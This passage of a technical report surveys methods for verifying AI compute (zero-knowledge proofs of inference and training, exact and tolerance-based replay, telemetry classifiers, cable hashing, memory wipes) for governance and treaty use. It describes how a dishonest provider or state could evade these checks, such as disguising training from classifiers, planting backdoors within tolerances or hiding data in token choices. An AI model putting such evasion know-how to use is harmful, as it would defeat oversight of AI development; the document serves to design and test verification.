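| What one proof checks | One token by default; optionally every token, by a looser test | Every token, random sampling and where the reply stops |
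| Are the weights hidden? | Yes, but not the architecture | No; about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19–56 seconds on one core |
| Measured overhead | 72–94 times prompt processing in standard software | 41–50 times Sable's own integer engine |

FlashProve's default setting proves that one token is the model's top choice given the preceding text. The setting for whole replies accepts some tokens that are not the top choice. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that it ran no slower in Anthropic's tests. FlashProve also does not check for truncation, so a reply that the provider cut short passes as a complete one.

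The larger difficulty is that providers don't serve the integer model. Anthropic compared 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic against the integer model's top choices, and none matched at every position. On two sets of ordinary text, the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times, so the lack of full matches is expected. A failed strict check is therefore weak evidence of fraud unless the provider has agreed to serve the integer model.

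Solberg measured how such an agreement would affect a model's quality and speed. On Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, the integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against 83.2% for the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The integer version generated text slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version when serving one request at a time, but ran at 79% of that version's speed with 32 requests at once. A regulator could impose those losses on a provider, but a state that believes it is in a race may find them harder to accept.

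### What the theorems cover

FlashProve uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also includes a verifier written in Lean, with a proof that this verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but neither the C++ verifier nor the prover's code has a formal proof of correctness.

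A bug in the C++ verifier could make it accept a false statement. A bug in the prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights or cause an honest proof to fail. A customer in a dispute can rerun the check with the Lean verifier, but a provider has no such remedy once its weights have leaked, so the unverified prover is mainly the provider's risk. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights, and this version does not prevent that.

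People still have to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the intended claim. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal drew a similar conclusion about VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to proof systems such as Sable for about 3% more work. Claude's Lean proofs gave strong evidence that VEIL's theorems follow from their assumptions, but Dalal does not regard them as a substitute for peer review.

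FlashProve is at about level 4 on NASA's readiness scale, a component that works in a laboratory, for the claim that a committed integer model chose a given token. Its level does not fall much if the prover is adversarial, because soundness does not depend on the prover's hardware or honesty. Few other mechanisms for verifying compute have that advantage. In September, Ansari expected zero-knowledge proofs of inference to take roughly 5–10 years to reach use. FlashProve does not refute that estimate, since it is a prototype limited to 1,024 tokens.

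### Allowing for rounding

Another approach leaves the provider's software unchanged and accepts small numerical differences. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, the provider records and commits to the intermediate results of normal floating-point inference. A proof then checks that randomly chosen blocks of the computation match reference values within a margin that reflects rounding error in honest computation.

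The guarantee is much weaker. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song accepts this because the usual frauds, such as routing a request to a cheaper model, corrupt nearly every block. If half of the blocks are bad, the probability that 105 random samples all miss them is 2^-105. Even with 2^64 attempts at drawing a lucky sample, a provider would succeed with a probability of only about 2^-41. Song uses three groups of 105 samples, for a total of 315. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work.

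Some frauds would still go undetected. Song estimates that a provider could save about 70% of the computation on the prompt by blanking out its early part at one layer, after which every later block is consistent with its inputs. Song excludes this attack from the guarantee as too exotic for a commercial cheat. That may be fair for a company, but it is a poor assumption about a state. The largest model for which Song reports a complete proving time has 0.6 billion weights, and a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

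Song also identifies a conflict between completeness and zero knowledge. If rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, each failure reveals a little about the hidden calculation, and someone who sends enough requests can exploit these leaks.

### A design for training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the 500,000-fold estimate applies only to one way of building proofs of training. Their design checks a random sample of the floating-point operations that the chips actually performed.

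Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to a specification of the training step, the dataset and the initial weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one complete step on them. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The auditor's own taps separately hash the traffic between servers. Without the taps, the developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened.

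The auditor signs the end of the record before anyone learns which parts it will examine. It then names a step, an intermediate result and some random entries. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step and supplies the values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs programs and proves that it ran them correctly. The machine confirms that the values match the earlier roots and recalculates the chosen entries. A running total counts the FLOP of each step, and the proof fails if the total exceeds a limit the developer declared at the start.

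Most of the reduction in work comes from sampling. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, computing one entry of a matrix product means summing the results of about 16,384 multiplications. Each multiplication takes about 90 constraints (equations that the proof system enforces), so one entry takes about 1.5 million. For 16,384 tokens, the matrix product has 268 million entries, and the auditor checks a sample of 4,605, which reduces the work about 58,000-fold. Special circuits for floating-point arithmetic reduce it by another factor of about 11.

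If 1% of entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses all the errors with a probability of 10^-20. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the sample has a 37% chance of detecting an error, provided the auditor picked the step that contains it. The check is therefore strong against a developer who ran a different training procedure and weaker against one who made a few small changes to the weights, for instance to plant a backdoor.

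| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for optimised code |
| Total added cost of training | 2–10% | Estimated for a $100 million run of Llama 3.1 405B |
| Storage for the weights of 100 steps | 81 terabytes | Calculated from the model's size |
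| Cost of the proofs | A fraction of 1% of the training budget | Estimated |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The total looks somewhat optimistic. It assumes optimisations to the hashing code that nobody has made yet. A simpler version of the code adds 1.6–3.3%, which would bring the total to about 3–12%. The estimate also leaves out tensor parallelism, in which several chips split each layer between them. Meta used it to train Llama 3.1 405B. Making tensor parallelism repeatable with current communication software reduces bandwidth by 64–89%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom code to avoid this loss.

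The paper lists 13 open problems, which concern less compute-intensive proofs, repeatable arithmetic, trustworthy taps and other kinds of training. Three are critical. Two of these are developing a fast, repeatable version of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, and finding a way to match network traffic to the numbers it carries. The third and riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a model with at least a million weights. The paper says nobody has demonstrated one, though its survey describes VeriLoRA as proving backward passes in finite-field arithmetic. The unsolved case is presumably the floating-point calculation, and failure to solve it would force a redesign of the protocol.

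The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet handle mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, and much of frontier training now involves at least one of these. It is at about level 2 on NASA's readiness scale, because the concept has been formulated but only a few of its parts have been measured.

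### Whether the cryptography will hold

Soundness theorems assume that nobody can break the underlying hash functions, and they depend on mathematical bounds for the error-correcting codes and on the Fiat–Shamir method. These assumptions are worth re-examining because AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) considers the AES result a small increment, since the attack would take 2^89 operations, but expects the HAWK attack to end that scheme's chances of becoming a standard.

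Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions from the BLAKE family, not on HAWK or AES. Two results from 2025 are more relevant. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov) uses a specially built program to defeat the Fiat–Shamir step in a proof system related to Sable's. An ordinary language model is not such a program, but the attack is a reason for caution when the prover designs the model. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart) disproves optimistic bounds that some designers had used to make proofs smaller. Solberg's soundness figure uses only proven bounds.

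None of these results breaks Sable or FlashProve, but it is not known whether their hash functions would withstand a determined AI-assisted search. Older and simpler components are safer. Solberg kept BLAKE3 throughout for this reason, even though compressing the proofs, as planned, will take more computation with it. The training proposal uses Poseidon, a newer hash function that takes much less computation to check inside a proof.

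### Idle chips and secret copies

Even a flawless proof covers only the data that the prover committed to. It can show that particular weights produce a particular reply, but not that the prover's other chips were idle. A company with 100,000 chips could validly prove every reply from 1,000 of them while training a secret model on the rest. Likewise, the running total in the training design counts only the FLOP of the declared run.

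A proof also reveals little about where or when the work took place. Song describes it as guaranteeing that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not as evidence of which GPU did what. The provider could have produced the record afterwards on other machines. A proof of inference therefore cannot support a claim about a chip's location or establish that a cluster spent March answering users.

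A provider could hide undeclared work by claiming that the chips doing it are generating proofs. If it set aside 7% of the largest data centre to prove one reply in 1,000, those chips could instead complete more than three secret runs of 10^25 FLOP a month. The verifier would have to check that the number of proofs delivered accounts for the declared chip-hours, using an independent measurement of how fast the chips can produce proofs.

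## Experiments that run the workload again

Rerunning inference takes no longer than the original run, whereas proving it with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time. A verifier with a suitable machine can therefore check far more work by recomputation than by proof. As in the designs by Shavit and Cankaya, the prover commits to a log of inputs, outputs and settings, and a trusted machine reruns a random sample of the jobs to check that the results match.

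Repeating a workload can take less computing time than the original run. A model writes a reply one token at a time, but the checker already has the whole reply and can feed it through the model in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on statistical checks of AI services, puts the gain in throughput at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

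Checking a claim by running the workload again is difficult because an honest repeat often gives a slightly different answer. Researchers have responded either by forcing the results to be identical or by measuring how much honest runs can differ.

### Why an honest repeat can differ

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, as with the bfloat16 sums described earlier. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 makes the total 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but at that size the format can only hold multiples of 32, so the chip rounds to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives a total of 0.

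Suppose this total is a model's score for the token "yes", and "no" scores 0.5. The model then answers "yes" with one order of addition and "no" with the other. Real differences are usually much smaller and matter only when two tokens nearly tie. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, produced 80 different replies, even though the software always chose the top-scoring token. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that such differences changed the accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights by up to nine percentage points.

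The order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it handles together, because its kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation) split their sums differently for different batch sizes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this in September 2025 as the main cause of varying results in inference. Results also differ between chip designs. Badash and colleagues found that a short sum of products came to 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100 and 0 on an L40S.

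Neither cause is random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya found only one source of true randomness, code that lets parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Few modern inference kernels do this. Tests of a system called *EigenAI* (2026) are consistent with this finding. Results from two separate H100 machines running identical software matched every time, while results from an A100 and an H100 never matched.

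### Forcing identical results

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle disputes between companies that run the same job and report different results. For example, two companies might each train a model for 8,000 steps and end with different weights. Each sends a referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, spaced 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, and both companies re-run the 400 steps before it with finer checkpoints. Two more rounds narrow the dispute to 20 steps and then to one. The companies then compare hashes of every operation within that step, and the referee repeats only the first operation on which they disagree. The companies re-run about 5% of the training, and the referee does almost none.

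The protocol is guaranteed to find the right answer if at least one company is honest and honest runs always produce identical results, down to the last bit. To meet the second condition, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on every type of GPU it supports. The first condition is harder to meet between states. If a government controls all its companies, the rival state would have to be the honest party, and it would need to repeat the whole run on its own chips with the prover's data.

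RepOps is slow because it gives up some of the chip's parallel processing. Other teams guarantee identical results only on one type of chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Nearly all of the slowdown came from attention in the backward pass (backpropagation), and the slowdown grew with the length of the text. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that making this backward pass repeatable in a widely used attention library can reduce the pass's throughput by up to 37.9%. That figure is for one operation, so the slowdown for a whole training step could still be below 10%.

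*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested repeatable fine-tuning, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes inference that gives the same reply whatever the batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes inference that also gives the same reply when the number of chips sharing each layer changes. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement learning library verl, gives a typical overhead for complete training runs.

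| What stays identical | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-weight Llama across GPU types | 67% on an A100, 374% on an older T4 | Arun and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama across GPU types | 126% on an A100 | Arun and colleagues |
| Training a 7-billion-weight Llama on eight H100s | 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096, 8.2% for 8,192 | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
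| Fine-tuning models with 7 billion weights | 9–13% | *ReplayAudit* |
| Inference at any batch size | 34%, down from 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's version | LMSYS |
| Inference at any batch size and on any number of chips | 10–33%, plus another 5–30% | *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* |
| Reinforcement learning | 10–30% of throughput, or more with a reward model | verl |

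The widely quoted range of 1.6–8.2% is therefore at the low end, and it applies to one small cluster with one way of dividing the work. The best evidence that repeatability is practical for a large developer comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that make training and inference repeatable from end to end, with minimal loss of speed. DeepSeek built them to find bugs and keep training stable, so developers may choose to accept some of the overhead of verification anyway.

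### Recording the settings instead

Cankaya's experiments suggest that inference may not need special kernels. If the prover records the chip model, weights, software versions, division of work between chips and batch size, the verifier can reproduce the rounding errors. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per pass. Using unmodified software on rented Nvidia chips, Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs of almost every model tested, some on texts of about 120,000 tokens. The exceptions used kernels in which threads add to a shared total in no fixed order.

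The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya extended this emulation to a complete pass through a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. For attention, the hardest component, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate numbers on a 4,000-token text.

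Emulation is slow, but a verifier only needs it for a sample. Cankaya considers a daily check of 3,200 replies from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. If 0.1% of replies were misreported, the check would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and emulation would need at least ten times as many. But the 3,200 replies come from only 50 batches of 64. If a prover put all its false replies into the same batches, it would face only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detection would fall to about 5%. The verifier should therefore draw replies from many different batches, which takes more computation if it has to recompute each batch in full.

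Exact replay can also expose work that the prover left out of its records. A prover might add undeclared requests to a declared batch, which would change the batch size and often the last digits of the declared replies. Kernels like DeepSeek's give the same result at every batch size, so a regulator that required them in order to make replay easier would lose this way of detecting hidden work.

### Tolerating small differences

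Exact replay fails if the verifier doesn't know the provider's settings or wants to accept several kinds of hardware. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead. After every 32 tokens, the provider stores the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, compressed into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes them and counts how many differ substantially. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

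In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest repeats across different GPUs and attention software differed substantially in at most 28 of the 128 values. The count was at least 67 when they added hidden instructions to the prompt and at least 125 when they used another model. They set the limit at 38 and had no false alarms or missed substitutions.

That perfect score should be treated with some caution, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing the errors in these same tests. The hardware test used 400 prompts, which would give about 6,800 checks per model and set-up. Even if all of these checks were independent, finding no false alarms would only show that the true rate was probably below 0.04%. At a million checks a day, there could still be more than 400 false alarms daily.

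TOPLOC also cannot verify how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and hand over valid internal values. Karvonen and colleagues address this with Token-DiFR. Language models choose tokens partly at random, and in most software a seed number determines the random choices. If the provider and verifier agree on the seed, the verifier can work out which token the model should have chosen. In an honest run, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

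When the verifier's token differs from the provider's, the size of the gap between their scores matters. Suppose that, after adding the agreed random numbers, the verifier's machine scores "contract" at 8.31 and the provider's token, "agreement", at 8.30. Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01, but not a difference of 3. Token-DiFR caps these differences, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest machines.

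| | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Intellect-1 and Gemma 2 9B, plus Llama 3.1 70B for substitutions | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B |
| Chips | A100, RTX 4090 | A100, H200 |
| Sample | 400 prompts with 512 new tokens each in the hardware test | 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens per configuration |
| False alarms | None observed | Detection measured at a rate of up to 1% |
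| Different model | Caught every time | Not one of the main tests |
| Hidden instructions | Caught every time, including a short one about tacos | Not one of the main tests |
| Quantisation (fewer bits per number, to save money) | Caught 16-bit work presented as 32-bit; 8-bit was hard to distinguish from 16-bit | Caught 4-bit weights within 300 tokens; an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000–5,000 |
| Altered sampling | Cannot detect it | Caught a wrong seed, and on Llama also a slightly higher temperature (more randomness) and a bug affecting 1% of tokens |

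When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from different chips for Qwen3 30B, Token-DiFR could no longer reliably detect the small temperature change or the subtler of two sampling bugs. It could reliably detect both when the two sides used the same set-up. For the same model, another standard software package produced honest differences about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, and Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of the main comparison. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, and the choice affects which cheats go unnoticed.

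A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and detected 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it cannot check sampling, so a verifier would want to use it alongside Token-DiFR.

Tolerance also leaves a dishonest prover some room to hide information in its replies. If it could change 2% of tokens, each to one of two plausible alternatives, it could hide at most about 0.16 bits per token, or 20 megabytes per billion tokens. That is far too little to send out a large model but enough for a great deal of text. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses this calculation for verification. The better an approved computation predicts each output token, the less capacity remains for sending out the results of undeclared work.

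### Checking a training run

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, the starting point for Shavit's transcript checks. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, and the verifier re-runs some of the segments between them, allowing for small numerical differences. Arun and colleagues explain that the method assumes honest training changes the weights gradually, so the verifier checks the segments with the largest changes.

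A dishonest prover can exploit both the tolerance and the predictable choice of segments. It can invent a history that leads to the right final weights, keep every change small and put the worst errors where the verifier is unlikely to look. Fang and colleagues published practical attacks in 2023.

Proof-of-training-data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, relies on the fact that a model tends to slightly overfit the examples it has just seen. The verifier tests each saved copy of the weights on the data the trainer says came just before it. If the trainer used a different batch, this overfitting should be missing. But *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and that both methods could miss them.

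Small errors within the tolerance can also add up over a long run. Honest rounding errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so in a simple model, 10,000 of them add up to about 100 times one error. If a prover nudged the weights by the size of one error in the same direction at every step, the total would be 10,000 times one error, and each step would still pass. Some newer designs still keep a tolerance. *OVIG* (2026), for example, has a committee repeat intervals of training on its own devices and allows for small differences between honest runs.

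*ReplayAudit* requires the repeated run to match the original exactly. It repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched to the last bit. It also tested what cheating this check misses when the records are incomplete. Without a commitment to the starting model, a trainer could swap that model undetected. Without commitments to each batch, the trainer could use undeclared data, and without commitments to the checkpoints, the trainer could forge the last part of the run.

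Donaghy and colleagues went furthest by training a complete model, OPEN-1B, in a way that others can replay. The model has 1.6 billion weights, and anyone can repeat a step of its training on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The training ran on many chips, but the software fixes the order in which they combine their results, so one device can reproduce that order later. This removes a major limit of *Verde*, which worked on only one GPU at a time and shares several authors with OPEN-1B. One machine would take too long to repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. That requires publishing all the data, code and checkpoints, which few commercial developers or governments would accept.

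### Replaying a whole fleet

A large AI company may use several generations of chips, change its software often and split models across chips in several ways. Any of these differences can alter the rounding. Cankaya found differences of 1–5% in a model's internal values between two versions of Nvidia's software. The verl documentation recommends full determinism only for debugging, testing and research, and advises leaving it off in production. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use varied hardware and software.

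A verifier can repeat a sample of the workload instead of all of it. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses 15.6 trillion tokens. If each step covers 16 million tokens and the trainer saves its state every 100 steps, the run has about 9,750 intervals between saves. Replaying 300 of them takes about 3% of the original compute, or roughly 490 chips for ten weeks, compared with 16,000 chips for the same period in the original run. This gives a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 1% of the intervals, but only a 3% chance of finding a backdoor planted in a single interval.

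Sampling saves the verifier much more work than it saves the prover, which must be able to replay every job because it cannot know in advance which ones the verifier will choose. This also limits the value of LLM-42, which saves money by making only selected requests repeatable. If the prover knew which requests were selected, it could answer only those honestly.

Tolerance helps the prover more, since the prover can keep its normal software, but the check is weaker. Alternatively, a verifier could check only inference, where recording the settings appears to be enough. Checking inference would suit a rule that companies may serve only approved models, but it could not show that nobody trained a forbidden one. The objection still applies to training. DeepSeek's work suggests that a developer can make its own training repeatable, but an outside verifier still has to reproduce the results on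 different machines. The largest demonstration of this with a complete training run is OPEN-1B, which is about 250 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

### Who was cheating in the tests

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the substitutions themselves and did not face a real cheat. Their choices mostly represent a semi-trusted company that wants to save money by using a smaller model or fewer bits. Karvonen and colleagues did test one simple evasion, in which the provider adjusts the temperature to disguise quantisation. It defeated a cruder statistical test but not Token-DiFR. Ong and colleagues list attacks they did not rule out, including using a cheaper model to write the text and the correct one to produce the internal values. Badash and colleagues object more generally that nobody has shown that tolerance-based checks work against a malicious provider.

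*INTELLECT-2* had the most realistic setting, using TOPLOC to check untrusted computers during an actual training project, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. TOPLOC is therefore at about level 7 on NASA's scale for verifying that a paid contributor ran a given open model. Replaying a hostile state's frontier training run is closer to level 3, because researchers have shown the critical function only on much smaller models and with cooperative operators.

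Several problems appear only at cluster scale. Someone has to keep the software, settings and saved states for months, and engineers have to find out how often failed chips and restarted jobs make an honest replay fail. The verifier also needs the weights and data, which were public or available to the researchers in these tests. A rival state would have to run the replay inside something like the sealed audit room in Cankaya's design, on machines that neither side can rig.

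## Experiments that measure the hardware from outside

Replays and proofs cover only declared work. A verifier can look for undeclared work by measuring power draw, data exchange and memory use, which all computing involves. Meters and cable taps can record much of this without the verifier having to trust reports from the prover's chips. Engineers have tested several such measurements, though mostly one at a time and on a few machines.

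### How training and inference differ

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. One full update for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is about 810 gigabytes | Chips that share a model exchange intermediate results, but mostly text leaves the group. A 500-token reply is a few kilobytes |
| Power | High for days or weeks, with sharp dips when chips wait for one another | Lower on average, rising and falling with users' demand |
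| Memory | Weights plus the records needed to adjust them, about 16 bytes per weight in a common set-up | Weights at two bytes each or less, plus working notes on current requests |

Chips in a training run work in step, so thousands of them may pause together to exchange updates. Patel and colleagues found in 2023 that training in Microsoft's cloud could change a cluster's power draw by up to 37.5% of its supply capacity within two seconds, while inference changed it by at most 9%.

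A developer can smooth out the dips in power draw during training but can't avoid the extra energy that the backward pass uses. But answering about three times as many requests would use as much energy, so a verifier can't distinguish training from inference by total energy alone and needs the pattern over time or a second signal. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of it is inference.

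Outside measurements can also reveal too much. Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that a magnetic sensor on a chip's power cable can pick up the structure of the neural network running on it. A prover would want to limit how finely a verifier's sensors measure.

### Classifiers and disguised training

The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites comes from classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, while Ansari describes it more broadly as identifying AI training. The figure does not establish how well a classifier separates training from inference, a distinction that most rules on compute would need.

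Heim and colleagues also doubt that the accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, so the data was tidier than a cloud company's. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a systematic test of such classifiers against evasion, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Two months earlier, Ansari had written that nobody had done one. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip: 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They disguised 421 of the training jobs, for example by mixing training with inference or adding idle time. Once a second, they read nine of the chip's own counters, including power,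 temperature and memory use.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses and then retrained it on them. This produced 20 families of disguise. To simulate a disguise the verifier had never seen, they left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All chip models pooled | 98.2% of classifications correct |
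| Training recognised as training | 98.9% |
| Other work wrongly flagged as training | 3.06% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, designed without knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% correct on average |
| The same, plus disguises designed with that knowledge | 92.2% correct on average |
| Hardest family of disguises | 43% |
| Trained on one data-centre chip, tested on another | Above 90% |
| Trained on a consumer chip, tested on a data-centre chip | Often below 50% |

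The 43% result is for LoRA fine-tuning by someone who had studied the classifier. LoRA leaves fainter traces in memory and power than full training because it adjusts few weights. Rahman and Tajdari treat an evader with this knowledge as a disaster case, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Under a treaty, however, a state would probably insist on inspecting the classifier before allowing it into its data centres, so the normal assumption should be that an evader knows the classifier.

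False alarms are a problem even with an honest prover. Suppose one job in 1,000 is secret training. Among 1,000 jobs, the classifier would flag about 31 other jobs and most likely the secret training job, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. A verifier can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more training. The classifier is therefore better suited to choosing which jobs to replay than to proving a violation.

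These experiments also don't measure the hardware from outside, because they rely on counters on the prover's chips. A cloud customer usually can't alter the counters, but the machine's owner might be able to. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold against an owner only if the hardware prevents the owner from falsifying the counters or feeding the monitor invented readings. They did compare the power counter with an external smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. A plug or wall meter can check the chip's reported power use, but not its reported memory use.

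The largest machines in the test had eight data-centre chips, and all the jobs together took about 117 chip-hours. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training spread over several chips. This is encouraging, but a frontier run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody has published the equivalent error rates for a whole data centre in commercial use.

### Recording what passes through the cables

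A tap that hashes traffic lets the verifier check later that the data the prover hands over is real. The hashing has to keep up with the traffic. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests on a link that carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second. One server generated artificial traffic, and another with a 32-core processor received the packets and hashed each one.

Two fast hash functions, SipHash and AES-GMAC, kept up with the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none of the functions kept up when packets were 512 bytes or smaller. At the minimum size of 64 bytes, a full link can carry 595 million packets a second, more than the test equipment could generate. Ordinary AI traffic consists largely of big packets, so the result is good for a cooperative prover. But a dishonest prover could choose its packet sizes, so a real device would have to handle the worst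 case or block any packets it couldn't hash.

The choice of hash function is also harder than the speed results suggest. SipHash and AES-GMAC each use a secret key, and neither is designed to resist a forger who knows it. The prover in Cankaya's system would need the key to recalculate the hashes, and might then be able to construct false traffic that matches an old hash. BLAKE3 avoids this weakness because it needs no key, but it reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

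Hashes also have to be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to share one by accident. With the smallest packets, this would happen after about nine seconds using 64-bit hashes, but would take more than 1,000 years using 128-bit hashes. But one 128-bit hash for every 1,500-byte packet produces about 45 terabytes a day on a single full link, which is a good reason to hash packets in groups.

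Amodo Design also tried a specialised network processor, which reached only 162 gigabits a second using its built-in encryption hardware. The ordinary server was fast enough for large packets, but putting one on every link would take up a lot of space. Amodo plans to try FPGAs, chips that engineers can configure for one task, which would probably be much smaller. The newest links in AI data centres are already two to four times as fast as the one in the test.

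Hashes do not capture signals hidden in the timing of packets or in the light that carries them. The Oxford design for hashing everything that enters or leaves a cluster includes a gateway to remove such signals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the gateway's architecture, which is meant to make it infeasible to send out the results of undisclosed work through the tapped cables. The closest working device that Cankaya has found, from Rice University, removes hidden signals from packet headers and timing. It runs on a reprogrammable switch, but a treaty would probably need a device with fixed circuits, which nobody has built.

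Information could also escape without the cables, for example by radio or through the power supply. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second than to stop them completely. At one kilobit a second, sending the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 200 years, but sending a ten-page summary of a secret experiment would take only about four minutes.

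### Filling the memory

Taps reveal nothing about data that was already in the cluster when the verifier installed them. A memory wipe, as in Plan A, is meant to remove any forbidden model stored there, and a proof of secure erasure lets the verifier check the wipe without trusting the machine.

In the simplest memory test, the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the prover's memory and then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen positions. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a prover that stores all of them has no room for a hidden model. If it uses 1% of the memory for something else, 300 requests have a 95% chance of including a missing number.

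Sending the numbers takes a long time. A rack of AI servers can have about 500 terabytes of memory and disk space, which would take nearly three hours to fill over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a faster method in which the machine generates the numbers itself from a short seed:

1. The verifier sends the seed, and the machine calculates a long series of hashes, each of which depends on earlier ones.
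2. The machine fills its memory with only those hashes that would take a long time to recalculate.
3. The verifier asks for hashes at random positions and sets a time limit.
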